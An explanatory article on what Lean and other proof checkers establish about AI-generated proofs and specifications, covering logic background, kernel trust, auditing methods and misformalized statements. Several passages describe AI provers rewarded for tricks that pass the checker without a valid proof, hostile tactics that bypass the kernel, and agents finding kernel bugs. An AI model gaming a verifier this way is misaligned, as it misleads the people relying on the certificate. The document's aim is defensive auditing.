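# What formal proof checkers can and cannot establish about AI-generated proofs and specifications

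## Formal theories, proof checkers and AI provers

A proof checker is a computer program that reads a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from fixed axioms by fixed rules. Mathematicians have long used checkers on proofs too long or intricate for a referee. In 2005, a checker verified a full proof of the four-colour theorem, which was first proved in 1976 with a computer enumeration of cases. In 2014, after more than a decade of work, the same was done for the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*). Engineers also use checkers to prove that software meets its specification.

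AI systems now write proofs of this kind, some of them far too long for anyone to read. On 21 November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that had been released the day before (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of code for Lean, a widely used proof-checking system whose shared library of mathematics is Mathlib. The communities were confident because they had run checking programs on the proof and knew exactly which statement those programs had checked. Judging how far such confidence is justified requires some vocabulary from mathematical logic and a basic understanding of how the software works.

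### Theories, models and truth

A formal theory consists of a language, a list of axioms in that language, and rules of inference. The list may be infinite, but a computer must be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. The last formula is the theorem, and a sentence is derivable if some proof ends with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes that a machine can therefore always decide whether a given sequence is a proof.

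Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has symbols for zero, addition, multiplication and the successor operation S, which adds one. A few axioms govern these symbols: zero is not a successor, different numbers have different successors, x + 0 = x, x + Sy = S(x + y), and a similar pair for multiplication. All the other axioms follow one pattern, induction. For each formula φ(x), there is an axiom that if φ(0) holds, and φ(x) implies φ(Sx) for every x, then φ holds of every number. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a program can easily check whether a given formula is one of them.

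A proof that 1 + 1 = 2 shows how small the steps are. In PA's notation, the claim is S0 + S0 = SS0. The second addition axiom gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), and the first gives S0 + 0 = S0. Substituting S0 for S0 + 0 then gives the result.

ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory together with the axiom of choice, is a far stronger theory than PA. Its only objects are sets, and most of its axioms assert that certain sets exist, such as an infinite set and the set of all subsets of any given set. ZFC is more than strong enough for all ordinary mathematics. It can define the natural numbers as particular sets, and under that translation every theorem of PA becomes a theorem of ZFC.

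Nothing so far has involved truth, which comes in with models. A model of a theory is a collection of objects, with an interpretation of the theory's symbols, in which all the axioms are true. The natural numbers are the intended or "standard" model of PA. Because the rules of inference preserve truth, every sentence derivable from a theory is true in all its models. For first-order theories, such as PA and ZFC, any sentence true in every model is also derivable.

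A theory usually has unintended models. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, is a weak theory that keeps the basic axioms of PA but replaces induction with the axiom that every number except zero is a successor. The natural numbers are a model of Q. Another model adds one extra object ∞ that is its own successor, with ∞ + n = ∞ and the remaining sums and products defined suitably. Q therefore cannot prove the sentence "no number is its own successor", although it is true of the natural numbers. PA proves it in a few lines by induction, since zero is not its own successor, and if x is not, then neither is Sx. PA's axioms also allow unintended models, though more complicated ones.

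The same example shows that a theory can be consistent without being sound. A theory is consistent if it never derives both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory derives every sentence, so for any sentence there is a proof that its checker would accept. A theory of arithmetic is sound if everything it derives is true of the standard natural numbers. Every sound theory is consistent. Adding the axiom "some number is its own successor" to Q gives a theory that is consistent, since the structure with ∞ is a model of it, but unsound, since the new axiom is false of the standard natural numbers. Logicians often ask only for partial soundness, meaning that a theory derives no false sentences of some particular form.

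A larger theory is a conservative extension of a smaller one if it derives no new sentences in the smaller theory's language. For example, adding a symbol Prime(x) to PA, with an axiom that defines it in terms of multiplication, gives a conservative extension. The symbol makes proofs shorter and easier to read, but replacing it with its definition recovers a proof in plain PA. Adding induction to Q does not give a conservative extension, because the sentence about successors becomes derivable. Some additions are hard to classify by inspection. Adding a symbol for "true sentence", for instance, gives a conservative extension with some axioms but not with others.

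### Proofs as numbers

PA is about numbers, but it can express statements about proofs through a method Kurt Gödel introduced in 1931, which assigns numbers to formulas and proofs. Suppose the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the symbol = has the number 2. The formula "0 = 0" is then the sequence 1, 2, 1. We can encode this sequence as a single number by using its entries as exponents of successive primes, which gives 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factoring 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so we can encode it the same way, using the codes of the formulas as exponents. If 0 = 0 is an axiom, its one-line proof has the code 2⁹⁰.

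Nobody would store proofs this way in practice, because a computer file is already a string of binary digits and can be read as a number. Any coding works as long as a machine can translate in both directions.

Once proofs have codes, "p is a proof of φ in T" becomes a relation between two numbers, written Prf(p,φ), where φ stands for the code of the formula. Testing this relation is mechanical. The test decodes p into a list of formulas, checks that each one is an axiom of T or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and checks that the last one is φ. It always finishes with a yes or a no. For any particular p and φ, even a theory as weak as Q proves the sentence Prf(p,φ) if it is true and its negation if it is false.

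The claim that φ is provable in T, written Prov(φ), means that Prf(p,φ) holds for some p. Testing p = 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find a proof if one exists, but otherwise the search runs forever without ever showing that there is none. A proof checker tests Prf only on the candidate it receives. Acceptance establishes Prov(φ), but rejection leaves it open because another candidate might pass.

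These notions let us state consistency in arithmetic. A theory T that can derive 0 ≠ 1 is inconsistent exactly when it derives 0 = 1, so Con(T) is the sentence "no p satisfies Prf(p, 0 = 1)", where Prf means proof in T. Even if T is about sets or something else, Con(T) is a sentence about natural numbers, in the language of PA. We can therefore ask whether any given theory containing arithmetic derives Con(T). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent theory of this sort derives its own consistency sentence.

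Con(T) is a Π1 sentence, which means it asserts that every natural number passes some mechanical test. Here a number p passes if it does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is also Π1. A computer can check any single even number by trying all the pairs of smaller primes, and one number that failed would refute the conjecture.

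A Π2 sentence states that for every a there is a b such that the pair passes a mechanical test. Many claims about software have this form. For instance, "this program halts on every input" means that for every input a there is a number b such that the program stops within b steps when run on a. Running the program can confirm that it halts on a given input, but generally cannot show that it never halts, because a program still running after a million steps might stop at the next one. Showing that a value of a is a counterexample to a Π2 sentence may therefore require a proof, whereas for a Π1 sentence a calculation is enough.

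### The kernel and everything else

A proof assistant is software in which people write formal proofs and have a machine check them. Most of the software helps to produce proofs: an editor, a library of earlier results, and tactics, which are programs that fill in steps automatically. A small program called the kernel decides whether the finished proof is acceptable. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) compare this to cryptography, where a simple verifier checks a certificate produced by a party nobody needs to trust. The proof can come from a person, a tactic or an AI model, however unreliable. Lean's main kernel has about 8,000 lines of code, while the Mathlib library held more than 266,000 theorems in March 2026.

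Peano Lab, a teaching system for Peano arithmetic (PA), separates building a proof from checking it. Its kernel, which does the checking, is 234 lines long. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes how the kernel receives a proof by induction as a record with three parts: the formula φ(x), a proof of φ(0), and a proof of the step from x to x + 1. Anyone can build such a record, even an incorrect one, so the kernel checks the two subproofs against the formula and accepts the theorem only if both pass. The De Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, is the principle that a small program, open to independent inspection, should be able to check every formal proof.

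Lambda Lab, a sibling project of Peano Lab, accepted its tactic layer's report of success without further checks. A 2026 audit found four defects in Lambda Lab that together allowed it to report a finished proof of Peirce's law, a principle of classical logic, without having constructed one. Peano Lab therefore keeps its own copy of the original goal and checks the completed proof against that copy.

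Some proof assistants enforce the division without needing a separate proof object, using a design named after an early system, LCF. They have a protected data type for theorems, and only a few trusted functions, one for each rule of inference, can create a value of that type. A tactic must call those functions to produce a theorem. In Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), tactics instead write out an explicit proof, which the kernel or an outside program can check again.

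Here is a complete Lean theorem, adapted from Freer and Subramanian:

```lean
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) :
    q ∧ p := by
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The symbol `:=` separates the statement from the proof that follows it. The statement is that, for any propositions p and q, given a proof h of "p and q", "q and p" holds. In the proof, the word `by` switches to tactics, and the tactic `exact` supplies a pair made of the right half of h, which proves q, and the left half, which proves p. Lean treats a proposition as a type of object and a proof as an object of that type, so the kernel works out that the pair has type q ∧ p and compares this with the statement. The comparison would fail if the two halves were in the other order.

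Theorems about programs take the same form. Freer and Subramanian define a function `enc` that encrypts a one-bit message m with a one-bit key k, and they prove that `enc (enc m k) k = m`, which means that encrypting twice with the same key gives back the message. The proof computes the result for each of the four possible combinations of m and k. The theorem's statement serves as a specification, a formal account of what the program must do, and its meaning depends on the definition of `enc` elsewhere in the file. Amazon Web Services applies the method to Cedar, its system for deciding who may access what, and work on the proofs uncovered four bugs that testing had missed.

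Tactics can be large and complicated programs without adding to what a user must trust, because they have to produce a proof that the kernel can check. The online book *Type Checking in Lean 4* states this explicitly in its chapter *Trust*. The user still relies on the kernel and the theory it implements. This theory, the checker's axiomatic base, includes both the axioms a user can list and the principles built into the kernel's rules. It varies from system to system. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), reports that Lean and Rocq use forms of dependent type theory, the HOL family and Isabelle/HOL use higher-order logic, and the main library of Metamath, a minimal checker for whatever formal system its user supplies, develops ZFC.

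### AI models as proof producers

A language model is one more producer of proofs in this arrangement. A person or another model first writes the formal statement. The language model receives it as text, along with the goals still to prove, and proposes a tactic or an entire proof. The proof assistant runs the proposal and returns either new goals or an error, and the model tries again until the kernel accepts the proof. Developers also train models on whether the kernel accepts their proofs, a clear signal of success that prose mathematics lacks.

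An early system, GPT-f, wrote 23 proofs that were added to the Metamath library because they were shorter than the existing ones. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof worked on the non-geometry problems in Lean. Jiang and colleagues report that it and a separate geometry system together scored 28 of 42 points, the level of a silver medal. Experts had translated the problems into formal statements beforehand. Newer systems work on whole research papers. *LeanMarathon* (2026), for example, describes one that turns a paper into a dependency graph of its definitions and results, then proves the results from the bottom up.

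By the second half of 2026, AI systems were proving results at the research frontier. In August, an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude proved that more than 66% of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis satisfy it, raising the proven share from about 42%. The proof was then formalized in Lean. In September, about ten thousand OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. Formalizing and checking that proof in Lean took another 17 hours, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira.

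AI-written proofs are often long. Proving a repeated piece once and reusing it can shorten a proof, and *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measured how much of this possible saving each proof actually made. The figure was 31% for the AI-written proofs, which came from 96 projects in the collection OpenAI released in October 2026, and 73% for Mathlib. Part of the gap comes from heavier use of automated tactics. Among proofs that use no automation, it narrows to 55% against 86%.

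The Riemann hypothesis is the extreme case so far. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof working with Claude and released it only as Lean code with a four-page note, so there was no paper for a referee to read. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reran all 175,187 modules through Lean's kernel the same day with no rejections, and found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

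When a kernel accepts a proof like this, which no person has followed from end to end, what have we learned about the zeta function, or about a program if the theorem concerns one? How much does the answer depend on the axioms the kernel implements? If those axioms leave something unsettled, would it help to add a layer, such as a truth predicate, a principle that whatever the theory derives is true, or a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness? Such a layer could make new theorems provable, shorten proofs or reduce what must be taken on trust, but it may do one of these without the others.

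## What it means when a checker accepts a proof

It is tempting to go straight from "the file compiled in Lean" to "the theorem is true". Several claims lie between the two, and each follows from the one before it only under an assumption:

1. The file compiles.
2. The kernel accepted a proof term, the explicit proof object that tactics produce. This assumes that no code in the file bypassed the kernel.
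3. The term proves this exact statement from these exact axioms. This assumes that the reader knows what every symbol in the statement refers to, and has a complete list of the axioms.
4. The statement is derivable in the checker's theory. This assumes that the kernel applies the theory's rules correctly and that every axiom on the list belongs to the theory.
5. The statement is true. This assumes that the theory is sound, at least for statements of this form.

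When a checker accepts a proof, software can help test the assumptions needed to conclude that the statement is derivable. Showing that the statement is also true requires a mathematical argument, which rests on a weaker assumption for some statements than for others. A true statement may still be the wrong one if its formal wording differs from what its author meant.

### Auditing an AI-generated proof

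How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* calls a proof attempt "honest" if it aims to create a valid proof, however many mistakes it contains, and "malicious" if the code goes out of its way to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. This makes sense even if the model has no intentions, because training it on whether the checker accepts its output also rewards any trick that gets code accepted without a valid proof.

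In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers, around 45% of which came with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has worked on formalization for years, wrote about them in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He proposed asking whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. For many of the papers, nobody had yet worked through these questions.

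An auditor first reads the statement, which means finding the main theorem in the code and following its definitions back to a library that experts have already examined. This can reveal that the code is about something else. Buzzard notes that in around 38 of OpenAI's 290 papers with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a similar audit of 26 Lean files behind a website that AI models write. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but the auditors had to correct thirteen sentences on the site that went beyond what the files proved.

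The next step is to compile the code, preferably in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Lean tactics run while the file compiles, and they can do anything other programs can, including deleting files. Compiling detects syntax errors, missing files and proofs that fail, but large projects can be difficult to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its AI-generated proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he tried to compile the 13 million lines in a sandbox on his own machine and quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled.

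Until recently, people who formalized proofs rarely faced this problem. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work and came to some 500,000 lines. The Fermat proof took 11 days. Whether a proof compiles can also depend on the version of Lean. Two of the 26 files that Artificial Wasteland examined had compiled when written but failed under the newest release, so an auditor should record the version used.

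A file can compile and still have a hole in it. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof:

```lean
theorem helper : 1 = 2 := by
  sorry

theorem main_result : 2 = 1 := by
  exact helper.symm

#print axioms main_result
-- 'main_result' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

Lean compiles this with only a warning about `helper`. The proof of `main_result` swaps the two sides of the equation from `helper`, which is a valid step, so the editor shows the double tick for a proved theorem beside it. The last command, `#print axioms`, exposes the problem because it lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, and Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom called `sorryAx`.

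Searching a proof's text for the word `sorry` is a poor substitute for listing the axioms the proof depends on. After an AI system, Aristotle, spent about 30 hours formalizing one of his proofs, Grechuk (2025) asked on the Lean community's forum whether it was enough that he had checked that the statement was the one he intended and that the code contained neither `sorry` nor its synonym `admit`. It was not enough, because a text search misses a placeholder in an imported file. It also misses a line such as `axiom cheat : 1 = 2`, which declares the desired fact without proving it. The axiom listing shows both.

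For an ordinary proof, the listing should contain at most three axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal when Lean groups them into classes, and `Classical.choice` picks an object from any type that has one. Any other axiom needs an explanation. For example, the proof may rely on running compiled code, in which case the user must also trust Lean's compiler.

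The list of axioms a theorem depends on can change even when the file does not. Artificial Wasteland describes a one-line theorem about even numbers that depends on two of three axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and on all three under 4.36.0, because the newer release finds a different library proof for one step. A project can catch such changes by making the build fail whenever a listing changes. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes a development that does this for all 56 of its declarations.

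A theorem can also include unproved assumptions as hypotheses in its statement, and `#print axioms` will not report them. The theorem "if A, then B" may need only the standard axioms even if nobody knows whether A is true. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes such a case. Fukui had written a sixty-page argument that no 3 × 3 magic square has nine different square numbers as its entries, and a journal's reviewer suggested that he formalize it. Lean accepted most of the argument, but he could complete one step only by adding a missing fact to the theorem as a hypothesis. His manuscript had shown that a certain polynomial was not the square of another polynomial, but he needed to show that it never took a square value. The first does not imply the second. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but when t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number. The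 Lean theorem was correct and used only the standard axioms, but a reader would have to check its hypotheses to notice that it did not settle the magic square problem.

So far the audit has relied on what Lean reports while it compiles the file, and hostile code may interfere with those reports. For example, a tactic can use low-level functions to add a theorem to Lean's records without sending its proof to the kernel. To detect this, the Lean Language Reference recommends replaying the proof, which means that a separate program reads the stored proofs after compilation and runs each one through the kernel again. A theorem without a valid proof then fails. Replaying still assumes that the format of the compiled files is intact, and a determined attacker could craft a corrupt file. Exporting the proof to a plain data format and checking it elsewhere removes this weakness, because the exported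 data cannot run code.

A replay shows that the proof is valid for whatever statement the file contains. But Lean lets users define new notation, so a file could redefine the symbol `+` and then present a trivial theorem that looks exactly like Goldbach's conjecture. Rute (2025) proposed a tool that would compare a proof with a trusted reference statement and a list of allowed axioms. The tool could reject some good proofs, he suggested, but should never accept a bad one. Lean's `comparator` now does this job. The auditor writes the statement in a separate "challenge" file, with `sorry` in place of the proof:

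```lean
theorem even_or_odd (n : Nat) :
    n % 2 = 0 ∨ n % 2 = 1 := by
  sorry
```

The AI's file must contain a theorem with the same name as the one in the challenge file. Comparator builds the AI's file in a sandbox, exports the result, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and compares the two theorem statements. It compares them in the form the kernel uses, after Lean has replaced all notation with the underlying definitions, so the AI can't make a different statement match by redefining a symbol. The auditor also specifies which axioms are permitted, and the example configuration that Lean distributes with the tool permits only the three standard ones. For the Riemann hypothesis, the challenge file imported only Mathlib and used Mathlib's existing definition, so nothing in Alpöge's 17 million lines could change the meaning of the challenge statement.

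The Lean Language Reference calls comparator the gold standard and lists what a user still has to assume. The sandbox and comparator must work, and the challenge file must contain no mistakes. The kernel must also be free of relevant bugs. This is a real concern because AI agents are good at finding them, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Lean now comes with four additional kernels that can recheck a proof. Finally, Lean's logic must be sound. Rerunning software cannot test that, because even a bug-free kernel for an unsound logic would accept proofs of false statements every time.

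### When consistency is enough

A Π1 sentence asserts that every natural number passes some mechanical test. To trust a theory's proof of such a sentence, we need only the theory's consistency, not its soundness. So someone who doubts that infinite sets exist can still believe the Π1 sentences derived from axioms about them, as long as those axioms are consistent.

The sentence "n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n" holds for every n from 0 to 39, so a person trying small cases could easily come to believe it. But for n = 40 the value is 1681, which is 41 × 41. If a theory that contains basic arithmetic also proves the sentence, then it proves that 1681 is prime. By simple calculation, it also proves that 41 × 41 = 1681 and therefore that 1681 is not prime, which is a contradiction.

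The general proof is the same. Suppose that T is a consistent theory containing at least Robinson arithmetic, Q, and that T derives "every number passes the test". If that sentence is false, some number k fails. Running the test on k takes finitely many steps, and Q is strong enough to reproduce any finite calculation, so T derives "k fails". But T also derives "k passes" from the general sentence. This makes T inconsistent, which contradicts our assumption, so the general sentence is true.

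The proof did not use the truth of T's axioms, so T's Π1 theorems would still be true even if the axioms described objects that do not exist. T must be consistent, though, because an inconsistent theory derives every sentence, including the false one about n² + n + 41.

Many software specifications are also Π1. For example, "This program never writes outside its own memory" means that for every input and every number n, the program does not write outside its memory in its first n steps. We can test any single case by running the program on that input for n steps. If a consistent theory proves the specification, no input can make the program violate it, at least as the formal model describes the program.

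The Riemann hypothesis does not look like a Π1 sentence. It says that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a known "trivial" family, have real part 1/2, which is a claim about complex numbers. But Jeffrey Lagarias proved in 2002 that it is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers. Write σ(n) for the sum of the divisors of n, and H for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every n ≥ 1,

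σ(n) ≤ H + e^H × ln H.

For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32, so the inequality narrowly holds.

The right-hand side is usually not a whole number, and a computer can only approximate it. For each pair of numbers (n, k), the computer calculates the right-hand side to within 1/10^k and checks whether this approximation shows that σ(n) is larger. The pair passes if it does not. If the inequality fails for some n, then the pair (n, k) fails for some k. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore equivalent to the claim that every pair passes, and this claim is Π1 because a single number can encode a pair.

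Suppose the kernel worked correctly and Lean's theory derives the Riemann hypothesis. The theory also derives Lagarias's inequality, because people have formalized the equivalence of the two in Lean. Fukui reports that Sutherland used this equivalence, and a similar one due to Guy Robin, to connect Alpöge's theorem to inequalities that do not mention zeros. If the hypothesis were false, some whole number would break Lagarias's inequality, and a long enough calculation in Lean would prove that it did, contradicting the inequality already derived. So if Lean's theory is consistent, the inequality holds for every n, and by Lagarias's theorem the Riemann hypothesis is true. Even someone who doubts that the very large infinite sets associated with Lean's theory exist can accept this argument.

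### When consistency is not enough

The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime, as with 11 and 13. Equivalently, for every number a there is a pair of twin primes above a. This is a Π2 sentence, and the argument from consistency fails for such sentences.

Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, imagine a mathematician who receives a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture and already accepts that Lean's theory is free of contradiction. This does not guarantee that the conjecture is true. Suppose there are no twin primes above some number a, but the theory proves that there is a pair. The theory can also show by calculation that a + 1 does not begin a pair, nor does a + 2, and so on for as long as we like. But no finite number of these calculations proves that there are no pairs above a, and the theory may have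 no other way to prove it. In that case, the theory proves a false statement without contradicting itself.

Bresolin and Mamino give ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) as an example of a consistent theory that derives a falsehood. This theory is ZFC plus an axiom saying that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the new axiom is false, but adding it does not create a contradiction. If it did, ZFC could prove Con(ZFC) by assuming ¬Con(ZFC) and deriving a contradiction, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

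According to the new axiom, some number p encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of ZFC, but no such number exists. For every number we could write down, we can derive in the theory, by calculation, that it does not encode such a proof, yet we can also derive that some number does. In a model of the theory, p is an object beyond all the standard natural numbers, similar to the object ∞ in the unusual model of Q.

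The theory ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) is consistent, so every Π1 sentence that a checker for it accepted would be true. But the checker would also accept a proof that a certain program halts when it actually runs forever. The program searches through all possible ZFC proofs and stops when it finds a contradiction. The theory also proves false sentences of the same form as the twin prime conjecture. For example, it proves that there are infinitely many ZFC proofs of 0 = 1, because repeating lines in one such proof gives another. Consistency of the checker's theory is therefore not enough to ensure that an accepted theorem is true when the specification says that a program eventually finishes or a server eventually replies.

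A theory must be 1-consistent, or Σ1-sound, to guarantee that the Π2 statements it proves are true. A Σ1 sentence says that some number passes a mechanical test, and a theory is 1-consistent if every Σ1 sentence it proves is true. ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) is not 1-consistent, because its extra axiom is a false Σ1 sentence. The twin prime conjecture, which is a Π2 statement, shows why 1-consistency is enough. If a 1-consistent theory proves that there are twin primes above every a, then for each particular a, such as a million, it proves that there is a pair above that number. This is a Σ1 sentence, so the pair exists. Since the same reasoning works for every a, the conjecture is true.

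In the 1920s, David Hilbert and his followers hoped to prove that the theories of mathematics were consistent. Kripke (2021) points out in *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program* that their method would also have established 1-consistency. They wanted to show that in any proof about numbers, one could replace each reference to "some number such that…" with a specific numeral and leave every line true, so that a proof that a number exists would always supply an example.

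Since Gödel, the usual reason for believing that a theory is 1-consistent has been that its axioms seem true of the objects they describe. If ZFC's axioms are true of sets, and the natural numbers are among those sets, then every sentence ZFC proves about the natural numbers is true, whatever its form. Applying this argument to Lean takes an extra step, because Lean's axioms are about types. Logicians already knew that Lean's theory is consistent if and only if ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is. But this was not enough to show that what Lean proves about numbers is true. ZFC is likewise consistent if and only if ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) is, yet the second theory proves a false sentence about numbers that ZFC does not.

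Bresolin and Mamino therefore proved the stronger result that Lean's theory and that extension of ZFC derive exactly the same sentences of second-order arithmetic, the language for talking about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. The twin prime conjecture is a sentence of this language, so the mathematician in their example can accept the Lean proof, provided they believe that the axioms of the extended set theory are true, not just consistent.

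### The appeal-to-authority objection

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that a person who has not read a proof does not know that the theorem is true, even if the audit finds nothing wrong and the theory is sound. He believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he will not know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

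Friedman starts from Descartes's rule that one should accept nothing until it has survived every doubt. The rule is impractical in most of life, but mathematicians can follow it, and he thinks they come to understand their subject by doing so. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, the claim that a straight line crosses a circle in at most two points. Anyone who tries to refute this by picturing a line that crosses in three will fail, and the failure will convince them. Friedman also cites the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every step. He objects that when a proof checker takes over the sceptic's role, the person who reads the certificate has not done any doubting.

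The main reply is that other people can repeat a formal check, whereas an authority normally asks to be believed. Fukui stresses that, for the Riemann hypothesis, anyone with a computer could compile the code, list the axioms, compare the statement and replay the proof. Sutherland published the exported proof with digital fingerprints of the files and the commands for checking it. The fastest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and takes less than four minutes on 64 processor threads, which is beyond most laptops but easy for a university department. Whether the kernel accepts a proof also does not depend on who wrote it, as Fukui learned when Lean would not accept a missing step in his own.

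Traditional refereeing is a weaker standard than the objection might suggest. Fukui cites studies which found that mathematicians accept many results on testimony, when neither they nor the referees have checked every step. A reader who trusts a published theorem is usually relying on a couple of anonymous people who read it once, and cannot repeat what they did. Trusting a Lean certificate without rerunning it also means relying on testimony, but about a procedure that others can repeat and have a motive to discredit.

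On the narrow question of whether the theorem is correct, the reply seems right to treat the check as evidence rather than authority.

Friedman's demand for understanding is harder to meet. Rerunning a kernel on 17 million lines shows that a derivation exists, but a person can do that without learning any of the proof's ideas. When Alpöge released the code, he wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument.

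People began working on that almost at once. Five days after the release, a rewritten version proved the same theorems in 112,827 lines, about 150 times shorter than the original. Fukui also describes a 265-page guide for human readers, which reduces the proof's central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but does not prove them. A reader with Friedman's standards would still have to rely on Lean for the proofs of those hypotheses.

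## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A kernel checks a proposed proof of a formal statement. It has no access to what the statement was meant to say, so it accepts a valid proof even when the statement is the wrong one. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) uses terms from software engineering to distinguish verification from validation. Verification, which is all a kernel can do, establishes that a statement follows from its assumptions. Validation checks whether the statement captures the intended requirement.

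### Two statements that look right

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard's article for the Xena Project gives a Lean definition that appears to express this. The definition below is his with a shorter name, followed by a proof that the statement is false:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

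theorem fermat_is_false : ¬ Fermat := by
  intro h
  exact h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0. The definition therefore covers the case a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, where the equation holds because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The proof assumes, as hypothesis h, that the statement holds for all numbers, then applies h to these four and reaches a contradiction. Adding the conditions a > 0 and b > 0 repairs the definition. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, point out that an AI system could make this mistake and produce a formally certified proof that Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

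Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made the opposite kind of mistake on purpose. He wrote a statement that resembles Goldbach's conjecture for even numbers from 6 upwards, but is weak enough to prove in one line. In essence it is this:

```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 6 ≤ n) (h_even : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧
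      (p + q) - n = 0 := by
  exact ⟨3, 3, Nat.prime_three, Nat.prime_three,
    by decide, by decide, by omega⟩
```

In ordinary arithmetic, (p + q) − n = 0 means p + q equals n. But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The last line of the statement therefore means only that p + q is at most n, and the primes p = q = 3 satisfy it for every n from 6 upwards.

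Karazoupis submitted his version to an online copy of comparator, the tool that matches a proof against a trusted statement, and all six kernel checks accepted it. That result was correct, because the theorem is true and the proof is valid. The fault was in the statement, which comparator relies on the user to get right. Karazoupis then tested the pair (3, 3) on 999,998 even numbers with exact integer arithmetic, and the pair had the wrong sum for every number except 6. Listing the proof's axioms would not have exposed the problem either, because the proof used no extra axioms and no `sorry`.

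The Goldbach mistake is harder to notice than the Fermat one. The Fermat statement is too strong, so nobody can prove it, and a person or model that tries will probably come across the counterexample. The Goldbach statement is too weak, so an attempt to prove it succeeds, and the only warning is that a famous problem was suspiciously easy. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a case where this happened by accident, when the AI system Aristotle resolved problem 124 from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than the one Erdős intended, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

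### How much code a statement depends on

Anyone who knows Lean's conventions can find both mistakes by reading a few lines. When a statement uses concepts that Mathlib does not yet define, the reader also has to check the new definitions.

The Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, concerns which features of certain geometric shapes come from polynomial equations. Mathlib lacks some of the concepts needed to state it. According to Buzzard, a proposed Lean statement of the conjecture, with no proof, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. A mistake in any definition in that code could turn the statement into a different conjecture.

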